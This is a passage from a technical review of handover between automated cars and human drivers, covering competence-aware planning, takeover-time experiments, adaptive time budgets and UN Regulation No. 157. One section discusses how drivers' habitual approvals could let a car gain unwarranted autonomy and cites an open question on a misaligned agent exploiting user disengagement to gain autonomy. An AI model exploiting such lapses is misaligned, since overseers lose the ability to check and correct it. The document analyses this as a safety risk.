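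Real drivers are harder to predict. The journal version reports override data from two safety drivers in a prototype car. For one unnamed feature, the correlation with one type of override was 0.27 for the first driver and −0.20 for the second, so a model fitted to one could mispredict the other. Most of the correlations are weak, and no single feature explains either driver's behaviour well. Two of the second driver's correlations, −0.41 and −0.55, are larger in size than the maximum of 0.4 that Basich and colleagues state.

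A later dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), extends the model to several operators who differ from one another and whose condition changes. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) is also about this *contextual* competence. The dissertation also covers feedback that people give in advance, based on what they expect the machine to do next.

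### Learning from success and failure

Whether a car passes a truck safely measures its ability more directly than whether the driver approved. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) uses outcomes of this kind. Its method selects either a human or one of the robot's own controllers at the start of each task. The method also forms a chapter of Rigter's Oxford thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022).

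A human demonstration costs $c_d$, the time it takes. A failure costs $c_f$, the time someone needs to rescue the robot. For each of its own controllers, the robot estimates the probability of success $p$ from the present starting position and the uncertainty of that estimate, $\sigma$. It then compares the cost of a demonstration with

$$(1-p-\alpha\sigma)\,c_f.$$

The term $\alpha\sigma$ makes the estimate deliberately optimistic, so the robot tries controllers it has little experience with. With $c_d=1$, $c_f=5$ and $\alpha=1$, it acts alone when $p+\sigma$ is above 0.8. The robot therefore tries a controller with an estimated success rate of 70 per cent and an uncertainty of 0.15. If the estimated rate stays the same but further experience reduces the uncertainty to 0.05, the robot asks the human.

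To estimate $p$, the robot gives more weight to past attempts from similar positions. It starts with $p=0.8$ but gives that value very little weight, so a single failure from the same position lowers $p$ to 0.19 or less. The robot also learns from the demonstrations and from its own attempts. For the controller that is learning, the robot counts only the last 50 tasks, since older failures may no longer be relevant.

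Rigter and colleagues compared this with collecting all the demonstrations first and then letting the robot act alone. The table shows each approach's lowest average cost in simulation and its result in a single run of 400 tasks with a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door. The last column is calculated from a cost of 1 per demonstration, assuming that every demonstration succeeds.

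| Task | Choosing each time | Demonstrations first | Human does every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks (simulated) | 746 | 934 | 1,200 |
| Driving through a gap (simulated) | 358 | 349 | 400 |
| Driving through a door (real) | 442 | 517 | 400 |

On the block task, choosing each time cut the cost by a fifth, partly because the robot could also use a pre-programmed controller that worked about 70 per cent of the time. On the simpler gap task, giving 130 demonstrations at the start worked slightly better. With the real robot, both approaches used 142 demonstrations, and choosing each time led to 60 failures instead of 75. This result is encouraging, but each approach was run only once, so the difference could be luck.

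The last column shows that, with the real robot, having the human do all 400 tasks would have cost less than either method. Rigter and colleagues don't discuss this problem. Learning might have lowered the total cost over a longer run, but it didn't within the first 400 tasks.

Basich and colleagues point out that this method fixes who is in control for the whole task and involves the human either fully or not at all, whereas their system can change how much the human is involved at every step. The two systems also explore differently. Rigter's robot learns its limits by failing, which is acceptable when a failure means that someone has to free it from a doorway. A car in the oncoming lane can't learn that way, so Basich and colleagues require permission first.

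### When approval means nothing

A driver who has approved the same manoeuvre thirty times may approve the thirty-first without looking. To see how this affects a competence-aware car, suppose that edging out is unsafe one time in five, and that a driver who looks always refuses when it is unsafe.

An attentive driver refuses 20 per cent of requests. Using the costs from the earlier example, the cost is 6 for asking, 8 for supervision and 20 for unsupervised driving, so the car keeps asking. A driver who looks only one time in ten, and otherwise says yes, refuses 2 per cent. The cost is then 4.2 for asking, 2.6 for supervision and 2 for unsupervised driving, so by this calculation the car should drive unsupervised, although one manoeuvre in five is still unsafe.

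This outcome is consistent with the theory. Competence depends on the human's actual feedback, so the car has correctly found its competence with this driver. The driver is also very consistent, and one who always said yes would meet the consistency assumption perfectly. Adding features doesn't help either, because the method looks for missing features only when feedback is hard to predict, and 98 per cent approval is easy to predict. The same inattentive driver also gives the permission needed for a new level.

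Supervision has the same problem, because the car treats a pass without an override as evidence that the driver was content, when the driver may have been looking at a phone. Once the car drives unsupervised, the 2020 model provides no feedback, so the driver cannot correct the mistake.

Feedback can also mislead in the other direction. Basich and colleagues describe a driver who overrides a car that is safely waiting for oncoming traffic, because the driver feels pressured by the vehicles behind. Waiting is still the right thing to do. If the car adds "vehicles behind" to its features, it will predict such overrides better, but it will have learned about the driver's embarrassment.

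Basich and colleagues explicitly assume that the human understands the machine well enough to stop it from attempting things it can't do. They suggest training people beforehand, agreeing on criteria for approval, and adding a signal for "I'm not sure". These measures help people who want to answer well, but do little to stop people from answering out of habit.

The same difficulty arises with software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as sending emails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a rule much like the one in competence-aware systems: if a user always approves web searches, the agent can stop asking about them. A mistaken web search does little harm. But *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question how a misaligned agent might use a user's disengagement to gain more autonomy.

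*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers check what they approve. Evaluators show reviewers wrong proposals, block them from taking effect, and record whether the reviewers notice. They also check how quickly reviewers approve proposals and how often they refuse. A car could occasionally ask to make a manoeuvre that it has already classified as unsafe and will not make. Suppose an attentive driver approves 5 per cent of such requests and one who approves out of habit accepts 90 per cent. If both types are equally likely at first, one approval raises the probability that the driver is approving out of habit to about 95 per cent, and the car should stop counting that driver's approvals. Drivers may resent being tested, though, and each fake request is another interruption.

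Another solution is to rely less on the human's opinion. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), a robot learns to predict its own perception errors and uses those predictions when choosing a path. The robot had over 80 per cent fewer navigation failures than competence-aware planners without this ability. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) argues more generally that machines can calculate useful indicators of their own competence from what they know about the world and themselves.

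*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for software agents, combines the two sources of evidence. An agent gets more autonomy for a skill only if it has performed well and a human has authorised the change, and it loses autonomy automatically if its work gets worse. Gated exploration has the human's permission but no independent record of performance, and it only adds levels to the profile. The car can return to a lower level if it predicts more overrides, but this too depends on the driver paying attention.

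For a car, the record of performance would have to be long. A car that fails at a manoeuvre once in a hundred times will usually complete 34 in a row without incident, as will one that fails once in a thousand. It takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Near misses are more frequent than crashes and would provide evidence sooner, but the car can count only those its sensors detect.

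## How drivers respond when asked to take over

A competence-aware car can learn its driver's habits over months, but on the first day it needs data on other drivers, and the 2016 handover planner needs such data too. In the earlier example, a distracted driver responded to an alarm by taking control with probability 0.4 in each second, but that number was invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A designer can instead use results from the thousands of takeovers that researchers have timed, mostly in driving simulators.

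### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reviews 100 articles from 2010 to 2025. Takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count it from when the driver's hands return to the wheel. The review counts it from the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent.

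A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019), which the review draws on, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers may well have been watching the road, so their average is a poor guide to how quickly a driver who is reading a book would take over.

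Traffic makes a clear difference. Körber and colleagues (2016) measured these mean times, in seconds, for younger drivers who had seven seconds to take over:

| Secondary task | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 3.32 | 3.52 |
| Phone conversation | 2.76 | 3.70 | 3.66 |

Heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds to drivers' response times, and a phone conversation added at most 0.4. Older drivers responded about as fast as younger ones. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), drivers who were reading took longer, averaging 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 if they were old.

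The review concludes from its table of response times that drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent. The table alone can't show this, because the only drivers in it who didn't face an urgent hazard were also the only ones reading. Experiments that change only the time available are better evidence. In one by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds to take over responded in 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds responded in 2.89.

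### Turning the times into probabilities

An average is not enough for a planner, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Li's young readers had a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common choice for data with a long tail of high values, the results would look like this:

| Seconds since the request | Share of drivers in control by then | Chance that a driver who hasn't responded does so in this second |
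|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 44% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 82% | 46% |
| 6 | 91% | 47% |
| 7 | 95% | 47% |

The last column gives $P_c$ from the 2016 model, the chance that control passes in a given second. An invented constant of 0.4 gives nearly the same total chance that control has passed after seven seconds (97 per cent), but after two seconds it gives 64 per cent instead of 15. The constant therefore makes short handovers look much too easy. With the fitted figures, the planner would more strongly favour a route with a longer approach to the turn-off.

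$P_c$ depends on the time since the *last* message. A car that sounds a new alarm every second keeps resetting that time to zero, where the fitted $P_c$ is about 1 per cent, so the planner would calculate that repeated alarms have little effect. The designer should treat a continuous alarm as one message, or record when it began.

The chance of a response depends on how much time the driver thinks is left. Wu and colleagues (2024) gave people 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over, and the mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. A planner that uses responses to a seven-second deadline to predict responses to a longer one will somewhat overestimate the chance of a response in the first few seconds. One remedy is to treat urgent and relaxed requests as different messages, each with its own $P_c$.

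### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one simulator takeover in detail. The driver had eight seconds' warning of roadworks in the lane ahead and took control by braking after about one second, roughly 190 metres before the roadworks. Judged by takeover time alone, this was an excellent response, but the driver then pulled into the next lane and hit a car coming from behind, 9.4 seconds after taking over.

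Drivers put their hands back on the wheel quickly in almost any situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites two studies in which the time they took hardly changed between scenarios, probably because the movement is partly a reflex. Drivers take longer to understand the situation. In the study by Wright and colleagues, younger drivers needed at least eight seconds.

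Researchers therefore also measure what happens after the first input:

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate steering or braking | The driver has begun to act | The action may be wrong |
| Collisions, or the shortest time to a collision | How close the car came to a crash | Hard braking can improve the figure but is a rough way to drive |
| Distance from the lane centre | How steadily the driver steers | A necessary lane change also produces a large value |
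| Gaze | Where the driver looked, and how widely | Looking at a car doesn't prove that the driver noticed it |
| The driver's own rating | Stress, effort and confidence | It comes too late for the car to use |

The review counts 38 such measures and finds no agreed standard, so two studies of the same takeovers could reach opposite conclusions. Studies even define the start of manual driving differently. *When Context Dominates*, the 2026 study of takeovers under different hazards, counts a pedal movement of just over 1 per cent as an input, which would record an earlier start than the 10 per cent used in the review.

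Takeover times can give the planner the probability of a successful handover, but they don't measure whether the driver is ready, the gap already noted in the 2016 model. A designer could divide successful handovers into those that end safely and those that end dangerously. The probability of each would have to come from the later measures, and would depend on the traffic and on how many seconds remained when the driver took control.

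### Whether more time always helps

The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the automation can no longer drive. Experiments usually allow seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers still had low awareness of the situation with that much time. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds across the 11 experiments in the review's summary.

Much of this variation comes from what the researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A study that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but not that it's enough. The review subtracts takeover times from recommended budgets and finds an average margin of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. It suggests that the best margin may be two to three times the takeover time. But if the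 researchers had tested longer budgets, the recommended margin might well have been longer.

The few tests of much longer time budgets gave different results. Wan and Wu (2018) tested up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Older people in a study by Yin and Pan (2020) preferred 45 seconds to 15.

The review hypothesizes that results follow an upside-down U, improving as the time budget grows and then slowly getting worse. It proposes testing this by varying the budget from far too short to far too long. Past the peak, safety would level off at a high value, while the experience would become less efficient and less pleasant. Drivers might also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

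A planner can avoid most of this problem by delaying the request when the window is long. If a car has a minute's warning that its road will end, it can wait 45 seconds before requesting a takeover. More time before the request gives the car more options, including a better place to stop. Once the request is made, extra time seems to help drivers up to about ten seconds, perhaps longer for older drivers, but evidence beyond that is limited. The 2016 model could account for this if $P_c$ were lower for requests that come too early, but someone would have to measure how much lower.

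### A time budget for each driver

If one driver needs two seconds and another needs six, a fixed budget gives them very different margins. The review's authors address this in a separate experiment. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, propose to set the budget separately for each takeover:

1. Predict the takeover time from the driver and the situation, using an existing prediction model.
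2. Add a buffer, the time the driver should still have after taking control. The buffer is 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.
3. Issue the request that many seconds before the automation reaches its limit.

A driver with a predicted time of 2 seconds gets 8.35 seconds in total, and one with a predicted time of 4 seconds gets 9.30. At 100 km/h, the second driver would get the request about 26 metres earlier.

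The buffers come from an experiment with 57 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while its driver did a memory task on a screen. Seven seconds before a crash site, the car beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. The driver had to pass the crash site and return to the right-hand lane. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty for the memory task. Afterwards they said how satisfied and how worried they had been, and how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked.

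Nobody crashed, but most people wanted more than seven seconds. The preferred budget rose with takeover time, approximately as

$$\text{preferred budget}=6.14+0.86\times\text{takeover time}.$$

Heavier traffic made drivers less satisfied and more worried, and they braked and steered more sharply. The memory task had weaker effects. It also made drivers more worried but didn't significantly change how sharply they braked or steered.

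Liang and colleagues then compared the fixed seven-second budget and the budget from their rule with the time people had asked for. The rule's average error was 13 per cent smaller, or 16 per cent smaller by a measure that gives large errors more weight.

This gain is modest, and the comparison gives the rule an advantage. Most people wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine would also have come closer to their wishes. The rule's buffers are medians of the preferences people gave in this experiment, so a new group of drivers would be a fairer test. The check also appears to use measured takeover times, whereas a real car would have to predict them, sometimes wrongly. Most importantly, nobody drove with an adaptive budget, so the result reflects drivers' stated preferences and doesn't show how safely they would take over.

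Liang and colleagues also report that drivers drove best and worried least with a buffer of five to six seconds. But every budget in the experiment was seven seconds, so a six-second buffer means the driver took over after one second. People who react quickly may also steer more smoothly, however much time they have. Researchers would have to vary the budget to find out whether a longer buffer *causes* better driving. The fixed budget also means the experiment can't show that the benefit stops at six seconds, because hardly anyone could have had a longer buffer.

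The rule also has an odd drop, where a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gives a budget of 9.35 seconds but 3.1 seconds gives only 8.40. The straight line above avoids this drop, giving 8.72 and 8.81 seconds for the same two predictions.

A planner could go further by using the whole spread of takeover times. Take the young readers again, with a mean of 3.61 seconds. A fixed seven-second budget leaves about 9 per cent of them with less than one second after they take control, which Liang and colleagues regard as too little for a stable manoeuvre. The rule's 8.91 seconds lowers this to about 3 per cent. But the rule would give the same budget to a driver who always takes 3.61 seconds and to one who takes anything from one second to ten. If the planner instead chose the shortest budget that left 99 per cent of takeovers with at least one second, the unpredictable driver would get more time. (Any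 such budget would still have to respect the legal minimum.)

### Whether the car can sense readiness

An adaptive budget needs a prediction, and the prediction depends on what the car can detect about its driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* rates the possible inputs by how consistently studies have confirmed their value:

| Input | Typical source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
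| Traffic and road | Radar, lidar, GPS | Widely confirmed |
| State of the automation, including the time budget | The car's own records | Widely confirmed |
| Hands and feet on the controls | Sensors in the wheel and pedals | Widely confirmed |
| Driver's age, experience and habits | Questionnaires, past trips | Moderately confirmed |
| Where the driver is looking | Cabin camera | Emerging |
| Mental state | Heart rate and other body signals | Emerging |

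(The accompanying text is more generous to gaze than the table, and calls it consistently validated and ready for use.)

These ratings concern the time a takeover takes, not its quality. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road only weakly indicate how well a driver will take over. They also describe a system that used several body signals and the traffic situation to try to tell good from bad control in the first three seconds. It scored 64 per cent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. If this meant that a reading was right 64 per cent of the time, whether the driver's control was good or bad, one reading would move a belief of 0.5 to only 0.64, compared with 0.8 for the camera in the earlier examples.

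*When Context Dominates* reports a simulator experiment that recorded 38 participants' body signals, brain activity and driving together. Participants took over because a pedestrian had stepped into the road or because a crashed car was blocking a lane. Before the request, they did nothing, had a conversation or did a memory task, and each person experienced all six combinations of activity and hazard. A wristband measured heartbeat and sweating, and a forehead sensor measured changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

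With no secondary task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds from their first input to get past the pedestrian or stop, compared with 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, averaging 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1. The conversation and the memory task made no significant difference to these times, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of two seconds in either direction. The times also exclude the period before the driver's first input, when distraction probably causes most of the delay. The result therefore doesn't contradict the longer takeover times in other studies.

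Unexpectedly, people rated the memory task as less demanding than doing nothing, and both tasks came with fewer bursts of sweating and, in some conditions, lower blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The researchers suggest that watching an automated car with nothing else to do is itself a strain, or that people neglected the tasks to watch the road. There may have been fewer bursts of sweating in total simply because the periods with a task were shorter, since the number per minute didn't change significantly.

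The experiment doesn't test whether context predicts readiness better than driver signals do, because it compares average signals between conditions and doesn't report how well one person's signals predict that person's takeover. A pedestrian and a crashed car also call for different manoeuvres, so a longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily a sign of a less ready driver. The pedestrian always came before the crashed car, so practice may explain part of the difference.

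The findings are still useful to a planner. The car's map shows where pedestrians are likely, so the setting is much easier to predict than the driver's mood. A designer can define separate handover problems for such places, as the 2016 model allows, or have the route planner avoid handovers there. The sensor probabilities need more caution. Suppose the designer treats low arousal as an 80 per cent reliable sign of distraction, but the opposite holds for this driver. If the planner starts with a 0.5 probability that the driver is distracted, one low-arousal reading raises it to 0.8, when the correct value is 0.2. A designer who can't check a signal against actual takeovers would do better to leave it out.

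### A simulated driver with human limits

Wray and colleagues estimated how often handovers succeed by running their policy against a simulated driver. A simulated driver is useful only if it makes the mistakes people make. Sun and colleagues built one for the first seconds after a takeover. Their model is also a POMDP, but the driver is the decision-maker and can't see the surrounding traffic exactly.

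The simulated driver learns to drive by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for progress and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. It has three limits that human drivers also have.

The first is *perceptual noise*. The driver misjudges distances, and the typical error at distance $r$ is

$$\sigma(r)=\min\Big\{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+(kr)^2},\ \sigma_{\max}\Big\}.$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the error close to the car, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest error, and $k$ is set so that the error reaches its maximum at 150 metres. With $\sigma_0=0.5$ and $\sigma_{\max}=3$ metres, the typical error is 1.1 metres for a car 50 metres away and 2.0 metres for one 100 metres away. The driver combines successive glances, so the estimate improves with time.

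The second limit is *looming aversion*, a strong reaction to anything that approaches fast. If an object would arrive in $\tau$ seconds, the driver incurs a penalty of $c\tanh(1/\tau)$ at each step. With $c=5$, the penalty is 1.0 when the object is five seconds away and 2.3 when it is two seconds away. The third limit is *action delay*, a lag of up to two seconds between deciding to steer or brake and doing so.

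No single set of values suits every driver, and a driver's values change as they get used to driving again. The program therefore keeps 20 candidate sets. Every tenth of a second, it simulates the last half-second of driving with each set and gives more weight to those that best reproduce what the driver did. It then uses the weighted average of the sets to simulate the next three seconds and checks for a collision.

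For comparison with people, 41 drivers aged 20 to 35 each did 32 takeovers in a real car body surrounded by a projected road. They were watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading, and had 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds' warning of roadworks in their lane. Sun and colleagues tested the model on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. The table shows how often each method predicted the collision early enough:

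| Method | At least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver with adapting limits | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Every car keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

Including human limits clearly helps to predict collisions that a more rational driver would avoid. But neither alternative includes these limits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adjusting them to the person. Testing a simulated driver with fixed limits would have separated the effect of adjusting the limits from the effect of including them.

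Testing only on collisions is a more serious problem, because a model that always predicted a collision would score 100 per cent. In this experiment, about 27 per cent of takeovers ended in a collision. If the model also gave false warnings in 30 per cent of the safe takeovers, nearly half of its warnings would be wrong. If only one takeover in a thousand ended in a collision, there would be over 300 false warnings for each correct one. A car that braked or steered in response to these warnings could cause more trouble than it prevented.

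In the one takeover that Sun and colleagues examine step by step, the model's predictions stayed within 3 metres and 1 m/s of the real car from four seconds onwards, until the collision. They also compared the limits inferred by the model with eye-tracking data. On average, the driver's gaze was unusual at some point in more than 75 per cent of the periods when the model inferred unusually high perceptual noise. The figure for looming aversion was about 66 per cent. However, around half of the periods of unusual gaze did not coincide with unusual limits in the model.

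Even the higher figures would include many chance matches, because any overlap in time counted as a match and the definition of unusual gaze covers at least 35 per cent of all moments. A comparison with randomly chosen periods would show how many.

The model is useful to a planner mainly because it starts where the 2016 handover model stops. A designer could run it many times from different starting points, such as three seconds before the roadworks in heavy traffic, and count how often a takeover ends badly. Those counts could supply the probabilities of a safe and a dangerous ending. They wouldn't help with $P_c$, because the simulated driver has already taken control when the model begins.

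### Drivers who know a request is coming

The two largest experiments here involved the same speed and a similar lane change, but their collision rates were very different. The Delft experiment had no collisions in 513 takeovers, while Sun and colleagues recorded about 350 in 1,312. Some of their drivers had only four seconds to take over, and their traffic was roughly as dense as the heaviest in Delft, or denser. Differences in the simulators and instructions may also have contributed. A designer who estimated crash risk from only one of these studies could be badly wrong.

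The participants also expected the requests. In Delft, they had a ten-minute practice drive and were told to respond promptly. They then received nine requests in a row, each 30 to 60 seconds after the car began to drive itself. Sun and colleagues issued one about every two and a half minutes. A driver who has been reading undisturbed for half an hour on a real motorway isn't expecting a request, and may need a moment to realise what the beep means. Lab figures for $P_c$ are therefore probably too high for such a driver.

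Simulators may also distort behaviour in the opposite direction, since people may take more risks when a crash hurts nobody. *When Context Dominates* warns that real drivers may respond later and vary more. Its participants were 28 years old on average, and those of Sun and colleagues were 23 and had slept normally, so we can learn little from either group about how a tired 70-year-old would respond.

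All 513 takeovers in Delft succeeded, so the data include no drivers who never respond. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent if every takeover is independent. But if some people sleep through alarms, the estimate has to be based on the 57 drivers rather than the 513 takeovers, and as many as 5 per cent of the population could be like that without one appearing in the sample. A longer time budget wouldn't help them, so a designer still needs something like the earlier "can't hear" state, even if a very large experiment with alert volunteers finds nobody who belongs in it.

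## What road rules require of a handover

Researchers disagree about how much time a driver needs to take over, but a manufacturer seeking approval for a Level 3 car must meet specific numerical requirements. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets these for cars that drive themselves on motorways. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

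The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without the driver. They may drive only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text, in force since January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop. Four later supplements deal with matters such as data recording, magnetic interference and lane changes. Their summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) don't mention the timing of handovers.

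### When the car has to ask

The regulation's name for a takeover request is a *transition demand*. Several things can trigger one:

| Cause | When the request must start |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings | On detection |
| A failure that affects the system's ability to meet the regulation | Immediately on detection |
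| The driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt | On detection |
| The driver seems unavailable | After a warning of at most 15 seconds |
| The driver brakes, accelerates or uses the indicator | Once the input is too strong to be accidental |

A driver counts as available if the car has detected at least two signs of it in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. This is a test of being awake and in position, so a driver who is reading a book can pass it. (Whether the driver is allowed to read is a matter for each country's traffic law.)

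Suppose a driver falls asleep and the car uses all the time allowed. It can take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable and then warn the driver for 15 seconds. After asking the driver to take over, it must wait at least another 10 seconds before stopping. It therefore begins to stop 55 seconds after the driver's last sign of being awake, having travelled about 1.5 kilometres at 100 km/h.

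### From the first warning to a standstill

The request must begin with a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. The car's built-in screens must stop showing anything unrelated to driving, such as a film, but this does not prevent the driver from reading a book. Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and include vibration, unless the car is stationary. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down but generally may not stop unless something is in the way.

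If the driver still hasn't responded, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which corresponds to the abort in the 2016 model. Except in a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre. The car turns on its hazard lights, makes the warning more urgent and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s². If it can change lanes, it must head for the lowest-risk stopping place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane.

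The driver can still take over while the car is braking. Once the car is stationary, the system turns itself off, and the driver can't turn it on again without restarting the engine.

### What counts as taking over

During a takeover request, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive before handing over control, even if the driver has both hands on the wheel. It can confirm this if the driver's head or eyes are mainly directed at the road, or if the driver is looking in the mirrors. If the driver grabs the wheel while still looking at a book, the car keeps driving and warning them.

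This is milder than the refusal considered for the 2016 model, because the driver gets more time to look up before the car stops. However, the check shows only where the driver is looking, and a driver could pass it in well under the eight seconds younger drivers needed to become aware of the situation.

A driver can also take over without passing the attention check, by steering hard enough to override the system, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or using the off switch. The force needed to override the steering varies with how attentive the driver appears to be. The car may weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay handing over during an emergency manoeuvre. A Level 3 car can therefore limit its driver's control, but only briefly and in exceptional danger. This would not have helped the simulator driver who took over promptly and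 then hit a car in the next lane, because the system would already have been off.

### An exit and a failure

The following timeline covers two cases in which the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the driver never responds. In the first, the car can't drive itself beyond a motorway exit, and its manufacturer has chosen to have it brake gently, at 2 m/s². In the second, the main control unit suddenly fails and the car brakes at 4 m/s².

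| Time | Planned exit | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The request starts, 470 m before the exit | The car warns the driver and starts braking at once |
| 4 s | The warning escalates, with vibration | The car has slowed to 42 km/h |
| 7 s | The car is still driving normally | The car is stationary after 96 m |
| 10 s | The car starts braking, 193 m before the exit | |
| 13 s | The car may start moving to the hard shoulder | |
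| 24 s | The car is stationary at the exit | |

The latest point at which this car could legally request a handover is 470 metres, with no margin for error. At full speed, the car covers that distance in about 17 seconds. With braking at 4 m/s², the distance would be 374 metres, or 13.5 seconds, still nearly twice the seven seconds that experiments usually allow. The time budgets calculated earlier from the adaptive rule of Liang and colleagues are all below the ten-second minimum, so under the regulation such a rule would be useful only for giving slower drivers extra time.

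A severe failure is one that is very unlikely and affects safe operation, such as the loss of an essential control unit or the brakes. The car may then skip the ten-second wait, and the manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will make it do so. By the earlier estimate for young readers, only 15 per cent would be in control after two seconds, so most drivers would be taking over a car that was already braking hard. The failure of a single sensor doesn't usually count as severe, so the car must immediately ask the driver to take over but keeps driving for the usual ten seconds.

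Because a car with a severe failure may no longer be able to meet the other requirements, the regulation requires only that it *aim* for a safe handover. The proof for the 2016 model makes no exception for such failures, because it assumes that an abort always works.

A sudden obstacle leaves far too little time for a ten-second request. A car approved for 130 km/h has to be able to detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over four seconds at that speed. It therefore has to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. Collision rates from experiments in which the driver has to avoid the obstacle don't directly apply to cars approved under the regulation, although a driver who takes over early and swerves could still cause a crash.

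### Where a planner would break the rule

Some of the 2016 planner's choices would be illegal on the road. In the earlier example, the planner showed only a light when a stop was a minor nuisance, but the regulation requires a sound or vibration from the start, and vibration by the fourth second, however annoying the driver finds it. The planner could still choose between a sound and a vibration at first, and could escalate sooner if the driver appeared distracted on camera.

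The planner can also abort the handover at any time, but it incurs a penalty. Suppose the driver is plainly asleep and the last good lay-by is five seconds ahead. The planner could pull in there, but the regulation makes the car wait until the ten seconds are up, and by then it has passed the lay-by. To use the lay-by, the planner has to issue the request early enough that the ten seconds end just before the car needs to brake.

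Once a request has started, it ends only when the driver takes over or the car begins its minimum risk manoeuvre. This matches the 2016 model, in which a car whose request goes unanswered parks even if it could have driven the next road itself. The rule is unfortunate at a motorway exit, because the car could often continue safely to the next exit. A designer might avoid this by first showing an informal message, such as "exit in five minutes, will you drive?", and starting the legal request only if the driver agrees. The regulation doesn't mention such a message, so an approval authority would have to decide whether it was acceptable.

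In other respects the regulation is more realistic than the model. Unlike the model, it allows for the time and distance the car needs to stop and lets the driver take over during the stop. But the regulation also permits a stop in a lane of traffic if the car has no better option, while the model treats every parked car as safe.

The 2016 model and the regulation also differ on who can start a transfer. In the model, control changes only when the plan includes a request for it. Under the regulation, drivers can take control without a request, and the system can start driving only after a deliberate action by the driver. A planner may therefore suggest that the car take over on the motorway, but nothing should happen if the driver ignores the suggestion. This rules out the model's odd result, in which the car pulls over because the driver prefers to drive.

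When the system turns off, it must alert the driver with a visual signal, and also with a sound unless the request already included one. It must not switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Both rules reduce the risk that drivers let go of the wheel because they think the car is driving, a case that the 2016 model excludes by assumption.

### Fixed times or planned ones

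The main argument for fixed rules is that somebody else can check them. A test engineer with a stopwatch can check whether the vibration starts within four seconds and the car waits ten seconds before it begins to stop. A policy that depends on an estimate of the driver's state is harder to test, because one unusual camera reading may change how the car responds to the same driver. The engineer would have to try many combinations of drivers, readings and remaining time, and a pass would still apply to customers only if the test drivers resembled them.

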